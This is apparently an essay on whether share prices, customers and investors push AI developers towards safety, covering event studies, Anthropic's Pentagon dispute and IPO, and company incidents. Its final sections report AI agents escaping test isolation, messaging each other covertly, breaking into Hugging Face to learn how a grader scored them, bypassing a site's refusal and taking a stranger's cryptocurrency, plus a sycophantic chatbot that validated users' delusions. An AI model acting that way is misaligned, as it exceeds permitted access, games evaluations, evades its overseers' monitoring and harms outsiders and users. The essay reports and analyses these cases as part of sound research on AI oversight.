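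These two studies do not show that cyberattacks are harmless to shareholders, because both are compatible with an average loss of a few tenths of a percent, which neither can measure precisely. Celeny and colleagues also found a statistically significant loss of about 1.3% from data breaches, though the significance was weak in one of their two estimates. But they tested ten types of incident, and with that many tests at least one will often look significant by chance.

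The losses are also very uneven. Celeny and colleagues estimate that the incidents cost shareholders $277 billion in total, an average of about $1.7 billion per incident, but the median loss was $123 million. A few very large companies account for most of the total.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also report that companies lost more after their first attack than after later ones, and that companies with stronger data-privacy systems lost more than those with weaker ones. Investors seem to react to surprise. They had presumably already lowered their opinion of a company with a record of breaches, so they learned little from another one. If investors react the same way to AI developers, a developer known for caution could lose more from an accident than a developer they expected to have one.

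### Studies of AI failures

Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI, mostly by studying companies that use it. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than earlier ones. Accuracy failures cost the most, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures, in that order.

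That order fits the evidence from older industries. A customer notices when an AI service gives wrong answers and may stop paying for it, whereas unfairness often harms someone else, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software. The fit isn't exact, because an unfair lending model can also harm the bank's own customers, and an inaccurate product is worth less to its owner even if nobody's trust in the company changes.

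The ranking of the four types of AI failure is less secure than the finding that AI failures cost companies money, because ruling out chance takes a larger effect when comparing types. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample of cyberattacks, three-day returns ranged from −28% to +33%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. If returns after AI failures vary as much, a study of 120 failures can reliably detect an average loss only if it is larger than about 0.7%. With 30 failures of each type, the average losses for two types would have to differ by about 1.9 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

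In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found a much larger average short-term loss, 21.04%, at five American banks and financial companies after AI incidents. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. The 21% loss is about 70 times the three-day average for cyberattacks. With only five companies, it could come mostly from one of them, since four losses of 5% and one of 85% would give the same average. A company that loses that much in a few days probably has other troubles. Durongkadej and colleagues found that the affected companies had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than companies without incidents, which is another reason not to expect a 21% loss from the next AI incident at a bank.

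Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in the event study *When AI ethics fail and trigger negative spillovers on customer firms*, found that a company's AI ethics failures also had negative effects on its business customers. This gives those customers a financial reason to press the company for safer AI or switch suppliers. But the customers' losses affect the supplier only if the customers act.

These studies contain little information about developers, and none gives a separate estimate for them. All five companies in the study by Durongkadej and colleagues are deployers, and Dong and colleagues study customer companies. Song and colleagues sort their 120 failures by type, industry, company size and year, but not by whether the company trained the model or bought access to it.

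The gap exists because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during the years these studies cover, so there was no daily price to analyse. Private investors value such companies in funding rounds, but the rounds are months apart, and many other events in between can affect the valuation.

Google, Microsoft and Meta had publicly traded shares, but AI was only one part of their business. For a company worth $1 trillion, an AI failure that costs $100 million lowers its value by 0.01%. If its daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a researcher would need about 86,000 similar events to distinguish that loss from chance. A flat share price after an accident at such a company therefore suggests that the accident's cost was small relative to everything else its shareholders care about, but not that it was zero.

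### Share prices after ChatGPT's release

Investors might also penalise careless companies before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked for this effect in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They argue that the release made investors more aware of what AI could do for companies and of the scandals it could cause, such as data breaches and discrimination.

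They sorted American companies by their ESG ratings, which score how a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. They excluded technology companies to focus on companies that use AI rather than develop it. From one trading day before the release to ten days after it, the lowest-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, compared with +1.0% for the highest-rated fifth.

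Low-rated companies may differ from others in many ways, so Ceccarelli and Wang adjusted for size, profitability, industry and other company characteristics. The lowest fifth's returns were still 2.3 percentage points below the middle fifth's, while the higher fifths barely differed from one another. Higher ratings still went with higher returns after they also adjusted for several measures of how much each company stood to gain from AI. The gap was much larger among companies with high exposure to AI. Of the environmental, social and governance scores, only the social score made a significant difference, especially its data privacy part.

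The ratings do seem to contain some information about carelessness. Companies with higher ratings before ChatGPT's release suffered fewer cyberattacks and data breaches in the following two years.

Ceccarelli and Wang think investors were worried about rare but severe failures. Analysts did not lower their profit forecasts for low-rated companies relative to others. But options that pay out if a low-rated company's share price collapses became relatively more expensive, as they would if investors wanted more protection from disaster.

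The main weakness of the design is that it relies on a single event. Hundreds of companies reacted over the same twelve trading days, so anything else that affected low-rated companies in that period could have produced the same pattern. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates on 14 December, the last day of the period. ChatGPT was also still new, and took two months to reach 100 million users. An investor who sold a retailer's shares in early December because of what a chatbot might one day do with its customers' data would have had to foresee that risk very quickly. The link with AI exposure makes an unrelated cause less likely but does not rule one out.

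To address this, Ceccarelli and Wang examined a second event, the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. They treat it as news about AI's safety and oversight, not its usefulness. Low-rated companies did worse again, mainly if they were highly exposed to AI, but the effect was smaller. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a three-day return 0.47 percentage points higher. The event may not isolate safety concerns as well as they suggest, because OpenAI's staff threatened to resign en masse, which gave companies that relied on its models reason to worry about their supplier whatever they thought about safety.

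Ceccarelli and Wang also followed the shares through 2023 and 2024. Investors pay less for a share they see as risky, so they should earn more from it later, as long as the disaster doesn't happen. Among companies with high AI exposure, a portfolio that bought the lowest-rated fifth and bet against the highest-rated fifth gained about 55% in two years. The same strategy gained about 16% among companies with low exposure.

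These gains look too large to be compensation for the risk that investors had noticed in December 2022. In Ceccarelli and Wang's model, a company's value is its expected cash flow divided by the return that investors require. If investors had required 8% a year, a rise to about 8.3% would reduce the value by 4%, roughly the gap between the top and bottom fifths. Yet the low-rated, AI-exposed companies beat the high-rated ones by around 0.08% a day after adjustment for common risks, or about 20% a year. Most of that was probably good luck or unexpected good news. Ceccarelli and Wang caution that the portfolio drew on only 211 companies, and they do not claim to have found a new kind of priced risk.

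Even if the initial fall was a penalty for weak management of AI risks, it was based on ratings from before ChatGPT existed. A low-rated company that then introduced AI carefully had already lost as much as one that introduced it recklessly. The careful company could recover the loss only if raters and investors later noticed the difference.

### From a lower share price to changed conduct

An event study ends a few days after the news, but a company takes months or years to change what it does. A fall in the share price shows that investors expect to lose money, but not whether managers responded by fixing the problem, advertising more, or doing nothing.

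Akey and colleagues followed companies for longer. They studied data breaches and 2,700 other damaging events, and found that share prices fell by 1% to 1.5% around both kinds. Surveys showed weaker brands after data breaches, and more customers left after the other events. The customer losses suggest that reputation has some effect, but the share-price figures do not separate this effect from that of legal penalties. The events also differed in whether they harmed customers or other people.

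Companies that had suffered a data breach then improved their IT security, which is the kind of correction that would be useful in AI. But after both kinds of event, companies also gave an extra $1.85 million a year to charity for four years. They increased their political contributions too, particularly if they had large government contracts. Companies raised wages by up to $1,200 per worker after breaches that exposed employees' records, but not after other breaches. Akey and colleagues describe this spending as rational, since each company concentrated on the people whose goodwill it most needed.

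After misconduct, companies do less for people whose goodwill they don't need. Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues (2024) classified 21,932 press releases from before and after major violations of environmental, labour and consumer-safety law in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*. An earlier version, *Remedial Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, covered 461 such violations between 2000 and 2020. Companies announced more good works after the public learned of their misconduct, but these typically did not benefit the people harmed. The companies tended to address consumers whatever the violation, and also employees and shareholders after environmental violations.

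Cai and colleagues think at least some of these efforts reflected a genuine commitment to improve. Press releases are also an incomplete record, because a company may repair a leaking pipe and announce only a donation to a local school. But the share prices in the study give managers little reason to put the victims first. Shares rose when companies announced actions for customers or shareholders, and did not rise when the actions were for anyone else.

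The difference from the improvements in IT security is understandable, because a company that loses its customers' data is also a victim of the attack, and better security protects both. A company whose image generator has produced sexual pictures of a schoolgirl is in the same position as the polluter, because the harm falls on someone else. It can try to restore its reputation by offering subscribers stronger privacy settings, and its investors may approve, even if the generator still accepts photographs of people who never subscribed.

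## Whether customers and investors act on safety concerns

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them. In the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

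AI companies' sales still grew quickly. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Earlier that year, OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 250 million daily users on mobile phones alone, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*.

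People can sincerely tell pollsters they are worried about AI and still keep paying for it. Someone who fears for human survival and cancels a $20 monthly subscription loses a useful tool and takes $240 a year from a company that earns about $67 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, without reducing the danger. Such a person can want every company to slow down and still see no point in cancelling alone. The people who worry may also not be the ones who pay, and none of these poll questions measured what respondents would give up.

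Voting is an easier way to act on a dislike of the AI industry than cancelling a service, because voters don't have to give anything up. In the November 2026 elections, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to *AI's trust collapse* (Pandey, 2026). Some were probably thinking about electricity bills rather than AI safety.

Businesses buy much of what AI developers sell, but there is less evidence about what they want. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers for *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024). Asked why their organisations had moved to a new model, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. The differences are too small to rank the three reasons. "Security and safety" also combines two concerns. A bank that wants its customers' records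 kept private, for example, may not care whether the same model helps a stranger write malware. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders, only 11% had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Both surveys are old for this industry, and neither put a price on safety as Zou's survey of consumers did for privacy.

### A buyer that penalised a restriction

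In 2026 the Pentagon, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for its safety policy. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

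The following dates come from the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump had meanwhile told all federal agencies to stop using them. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

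Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed about the government's motive. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. The majority wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its opinions on regulation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

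The disagreement affects what can be learned about markets from the case. If Lin is right, a government used its power to silence a critic, which no ordinary customer could do. On the appeals court's account, a buyer wanted a product without restrictions and stopped dealing with a seller that insisted on them. A rival willing to sell on terms closer to the buyer's was available the same day. Reputation models describe this kind of pressure, but here it pushes the seller towards fewer safeguards.

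The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, which earns that much in little more than a day at its third-quarter pace. But the order also covered defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and the dispute could frighten customers with no connection to the military. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

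### The customers who switched

Consumers, by contrast, moved away from ChatGPT after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on Friday 27 February. Americans deleted the app almost four times as often on the Saturday as on the Friday, according to the market-research firm Sensor Tower. From that Saturday to the following Tuesday, daily deletions averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reported from the same firm's data that new American downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday. Claude became the most downloaded app in the country.

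How many users these percentages represent depends on how many people delete the app on a normal day. Suppose that one user in 1,000 does. At three times that rate for four days, OpenAI would have lost 12 users in 1,000 instead of 4, or an extra 0.8% of its American app users. Some of them may have reinstalled the app later or kept using ChatGPT in a web browser, and deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription. Claude's gains are also hard to attribute entirely to the dispute, because its web traffic grew by nearly 300% over the year, according to ContentGrip. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

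But OpenAI did change course within days of the unpopular deal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company shouldn't have rushed the deal out on a Friday, and announced that it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. In the record of 2026, this is about as close as customers came to correcting an AI developer, though they may not have been the only cause. Altman was also facing criticism from people who weren't customers, and employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

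It was also unusually easy for customers to act on their concerns in this case. Two companies had made opposite decisions a day apart, the story was widely covered, and a substitute was readily available. Customers were reacting to a contract they could understand rather than to a technical failure or an injury, since no model had yet hurt anyone under the new deal.

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and more such revelations about AI companies followed. If customers had punished OpenAI for this, Anthropic should have gained ground that quarter, unless its own security incidents put customers off just as much. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others. He attributes this to the quality of the models, saying that users disliked several versions of Claude and that OpenAI's new Astra model was impressive. He also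 mentions problems with how long Anthropic's Fable model retains data, which concerns customers' own information. None of his explanations involves harm to outsiders. This is one writer's reading of a quarter's sales, but it fits the studies of other industries, in which consumers did little about irresponsible behaviour that didn't affect them.

### What investors paid, and when

Private investors and then the stock market put much higher prices on the leading developers during the same year. youraireference.pages.dev (2026), an unsigned site, gives Anthropic's valuation in December 2025 as $183 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, sets the later funding rounds beside changes in Anthropic's safety policy. The main dates are:

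| Date | Money | Safety or ethics news |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause development if safeguards fall behind (24 February), then refuses the Pentagon's term (26 February) |
| March 2026 | OpenAI raises $122 billion at $852 billion | Users protest against OpenAI's Pentagon deal |
| Late May 2026 | Anthropic raises $65 billion at $965 billion | Anthropic's lawsuits against the government continue |
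| July to September 2026 | Anthropic's revenue grows by 45% in a quarter | The Hugging Face break-in becomes public, and other disclosures follow |
| 18 and 19 November 2026 | Anthropic sells shares for $81 billion at $1.5 trillion | More than 1,000 people sign a statement calling Anthropic unsafe |

The dates in this table are consistent with investors being indifferent to safety, but they can't show on their own what investors thought about it. In the last week of February Anthropic abandoned one safety commitment and, two days later, gave up a government contract to keep another. Its valuation then rose two and a half times in about three months. Probably neither decision explains much of that rise, which came with very fast growth in sales. But someone could cite the first decision as evidence that investors reward recklessness, or the second as evidence that they reward principle.

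A company's valuation can also rise by less than it would have without safety troubles, and the table would not show the difference. If Anthropic would have been worth $1.6 trillion in November without the year's safety troubles, those troubles cost its shareholders $100 billion.

In mid-November, Anthropic's expected valuation was about $600 billion below what investors had imagined a few months earlier. No event study could show how much of that drop was a penalty for the industry's accidents, because Pandey lists several other pressures that reached the company at about the same time. Voters had turned against data centres, and a Democratic Congress was preparing AI laws. Investors doubted that the industry's enormous spending would pay off. Nvidia, which makes most of the industry's chips, lost nearly a quarter of its value after reports about its chief executive's private life. Anthropic's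 growth had also slowed.

### The statement and the share sale

The days around the share sale come slightly closer to testing whether investors act on safety concerns. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety and its allies published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its safety image to court investors even as it weakened its pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and some people with businesses of their own to promote, such as a co-founder of the rival developer xAI. The Center led the effort, which gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN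 #86*.

Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. On the evening of the statement, it sold 980 million at $83 (Ortutay, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The next day the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

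Buyers paid more than Anthropic had first asked, after a Nobel laureate and a thousand others had warned them that the company was unsafe. The warning therefore did not make demand collapse, though it may have had a smaller effect. Investors had placed most of their orders before the statement appeared, and it contained little new information because Anthropic's dropped commitment had been public for nine months. Most importantly, the signatories were warning about a danger to humanity, and an investor can believe them and still expect the shares to rise.

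### What the filing told them

Anthropic had itself warned investors of the danger. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a document describing its business and whatever might make the shares lose value. By Nolan's count, roughly 94 of the 300 or so pages in Anthropic's filing deal with risks. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without anyone intervening. It said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this might make their alignment harder for it to measure. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

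Readers differ on how frank the filing is. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thought Anthropic mentioned extinction only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also interpreted the filing as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else.

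This is partly because the law requires the filing to disclose risks to the investment, so harm to a stranger belongs there only to the extent that it may lead to a lawsuit, a regulation or a lost customer. Caution can also count as a risk. Anthropic's refusal to loosen safeguards displeased the Pentagon, and the company had to list that displeasure as a threat to sales. In *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, a Morningstar analyst similarly advised investors before the IPO to look for serious safety incidents in the filing, and also to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit what the company could earn from its best models.

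Unlike most companies, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors who bought its shares therefore agreed in advance that it might sometimes give up profit. They still paid a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, either because they accept that possibility or because they don't expect the company to give up much.

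### A billion dollars in a trillion and a half

If a court fined Anthropic $1 billion for an accident, the fine would equal about 0.07% of the company's $1.5 trillion value, or between five and six cents on each $83 share. On its first afternoon of trading, the company's value fell by about $260 billion between the opening price and the close, though there had been no accident. Nobody could detect the effect of a $1 billion fine among price movements of that size.

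Almost all of the $1.5 trillion reflects profits that investors expect in later years, since the price was about 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. If investors require a return of 10% a year, delaying all future profits by three months lowers the company's value by 2.4%, or $35 billion. Spending three more months on testing would therefore break even only if the developer expected it to avoid $35 billion in penalties. If the chance of being caught were one in five, as in the first invented example, the penalty would have to be $175 billion. The delay would cost more if rivals took customers in the meantime.

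In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports the same worry from people in the industry. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and they will have to outpace their competitors to earn it back. Mills also reports the counterargument that developers could face civil or criminal liability if they fail to make their products safe.

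Even if fines are small relative to a company's value, an accident can still be a serious financial threat, because a more valuable company has more future business to lose. If an accident raised investors' estimate of the chance that governments would permanently shut this company down by one percentage point, its value would fall by $15 billion before any court heard the case. Klein and Leffler make this point about growing companies, which have more future sales to lose. The argument holds only if accidents put those sales at risk, and by the summer of 2026 investors had seen several accidents but no developer put out of business.

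Investors did react to news about revenue. According to Mowshowitz, traders in prediction markets on Anthropic's value marked it down by about 4% when the company's third-quarter revenue became known, because revenue had grown by "only" 45% in three months. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that would be a loss of $60 billion, or sixty times the imagined fine. Slow growth hadn't hurt anyone, but the news was public and plainly concerned Anthropic. The price moved at once, which gave the company prompt feedback, but that feedback encouraged it to sell more.

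Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that pressure to meet profit forecasts can make work less safe. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies' injury records with stock analysts' profit forecasts. Workers were injured more often at companies that had just met or narrowly beaten the forecast than at those that had missed it or beaten it comfortably. The companies that had only just reached the forecast had also given their employees more work and cut optional spending. Managers trying to avoid punishment from investors had apparently let more of their workers get hurt. Anthropic now has quarterly forecasts to meet, and OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027.

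### Would a downturn correct them?

Some critics of the AI industry hope that falling share prices would correct developers' conduct where accidents haven't. For that to happen, prices would have to fall further for careless developers than for careful ones, but a fall caused by doubts about AI profits hits both alike. A crash would still reduce the money available for training larger models, and in models of AI races, companies race less hard when the prize is smaller.

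There is also good evidence that companies become less safe when they are short of money. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that injury rates at American companies rose with a company's debts and after its cash flow fell, and declined when unexpected cash came in. Bad management might cause both money trouble and accidents, so the response to windfalls unrelated to management helps to separate the effect of money from the effect of management.

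In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose found a similar pattern among 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines, particularly the smaller ones, had more accidents and incidents. Bad management may explain more of this result than of Cohn and Wardlaw's. Reputation ought to be a strong incentive for safety in this industry, because passengers are customers and a crash is impossible to hide.

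AI developers have a good deal of room before they reach that point. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in Anthropic's accounts before the share sale, which brought in roughly another $79 billion for the company itself. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion on computing power over the coming years, with $70 billion due in the next twelve months, according to Ortutay. It could therefore get through a bad year on what it has. In a longer slump, its contracts would still require it to pay for computing power, but no such contract requires it to spend three months testing a model, so testing would be easier to cut. Anthropic might still cut other things first, since its safety record is part of what it sells, but a developer without that reputation would have less reason to spare testing.

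### The case for patient money

Others think the market rewards safety more than this implies. Long-term investors lose if a company ruins itself for one good year. Business customers lose money whenever a model makes things up or deletes a file, so they should pay for one that doesn't. On this view, Anthropic, the developer that talks most about safety, should do well, and its valuation did pass OpenAI's latest in May 2026, while it was fighting the Pentagon over its restrictions. Some evidence from other industries also supports this view. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with more injuries were worth substantially less.

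I would not dismiss this argument, but Anthropic's success supports it less than it seems to. Customers may have chosen Claude because it writes software well. The investors most inclined to be patient can do little except sell if they are disappointed, because the founders control most of the votes. The statement's signatories would answer that the market is rewarding an image of safety that buyers have few ways to check.

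Reliability is also different from restraint, because a reliable model does what its customer asks every time. The Pentagon saw Claude's built-in restrictions as a defect. The appeals court accepted that they had more than once stopped Claude from carrying out tasks that government users requested, and that the Pentagon could no longer be sure the model would perform as intended.

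## What AI companies changed after harm became public

Several AI developers had serious failures in 2025 and 2026 and published accounts of them. For each failure, one can ask whom the product harmed, who discovered the harm, what the company lost as a result, what it changed, and which pressure led to the change.

### The update that users liked

A chatbot that flatters people mostly harms its own users, so customers ought to be able to correct this failure easily. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

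OpenAI had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra training signal. It later concluded that this change and others had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well in the usual pre-release tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were the only evidence against the update, and OpenAI released it.

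*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that those numbers included how often users came back. Four employees said that people who tried this version were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had objected that it was too eager to praise users and keep them talking. Cheng and colleagues later found the same preference for flattery in their experiments, after it had led OpenAI to release this version.

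Once everyone had the update, users' complaints led OpenAI to start correcting it within a weekend. The most vocal users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe", suggested as a joke, had potential. On Sunday OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that steer the model, and on Monday it started restoring an earlier version. The people who complained were probably not typical, since users in the trial had liked the same model. But public ridicule reached the company much faster than a fall in subscriptions would have.

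The ridicule led OpenAI to remove only the most obvious flattery. The company went back to its March version, which was also sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people spent hours a day with ChatGPT that spring and summer while it agreed with their delusions. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Some of these people might have had a crisis anyway, and the count isn't limited to one version of the model.

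OpenAI had been searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. After releasing GPT-5 in August, it looked for signs of distress and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. GPT-5 was less agreeable than GPT-4o, and Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two found it better at recognising mental health problems. The first wrongful-death lawsuit came later in August, too late to have shaped the model. The changes more likely came from worried emails to the company, press reports and OpenAI's own research with MIT, which had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes.

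Customers then pushed back against these changes. Some found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend, and OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for them. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from its users. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people were still using it every day.

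The episode embarrassed OpenAI, but the company didn't visibly lose customers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the withdrawal, reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, and there were 800 million by the autumn. OpenAI also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. That promise addresses the mistake OpenAI made in April, but outsiders can't tell how often the company has blocked a release for this reason since.

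### Safeguards for customers and for everyone else

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had not asked them to do anything, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than the models it sells. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those 198 tasks found a way to leave messages for one another and got onto the internet before the break-in.

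In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how OpenAI's software would score the test. They did not investigate OpenAI's planned repairs, so the public must rely on the company's own account of most of what it changed.

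Hugging Face noticed the attack first and reported it to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI could have noticed much sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board, and testing resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

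OpenAI already had tools that could have prevented much of this, and it used them for its customers. In later tests, adding the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It had a technical reason to remove some safeguards for testing, because they hide what a model can do. That reason is weaker for monitoring, which can be done without changing the test. OpenAI may have protected customers first because failures they see would obviously hurt its business.

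After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company isolated its tests more thoroughly and extended monitoring to them. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also expanded the training that rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible. It wrote that the work had come at "significant cost" and had delayed its research.

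OpenAI imposed that cost on itself, and there is little sign that customers forced it to. In July, executives at other AI companies publicly demanded a fuller account (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI promised one. OpenAI also had a reason to protect itself, because the agents had gained control of part of its own research network too. The companies in Akey and colleagues' study that improved their IT security after data breaches would have had a similar motive. OpenAI attributed its new safeguards partly to the abilities of its next model, Astra, so it might have introduced some of them even without the break-in.

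### What OpenAI found when it looked back

The Medicare breach happened three weeks before the one at Hugging Face, but OpenAI found it only by going through old records. The agent turned to Medicare's statistics portal after failing to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency, according to Information Age. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

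A government can respond to a small harm in ways that an ordinary bystander can't. Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. Such a law could cost OpenAI far more than the breach did, though it would also apply to developers that had not broken into anything.

OpenAI had meanwhile started publishing reports of its agents' misconduct. The first six reports under its new disclosure framework appeared in mid-September, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). A month later, its disclosures page listed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a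 government website that had at first refused its request. In another, an agent made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

The hospital case also shows that rewards inside a company can fail in the same way as market rewards. An automated grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct even though the agent had bypassed the website's controls to get them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that something similar was behind the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that when a grader doesn't detect cheating, it rewards it and makes further cheating more likely. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading.

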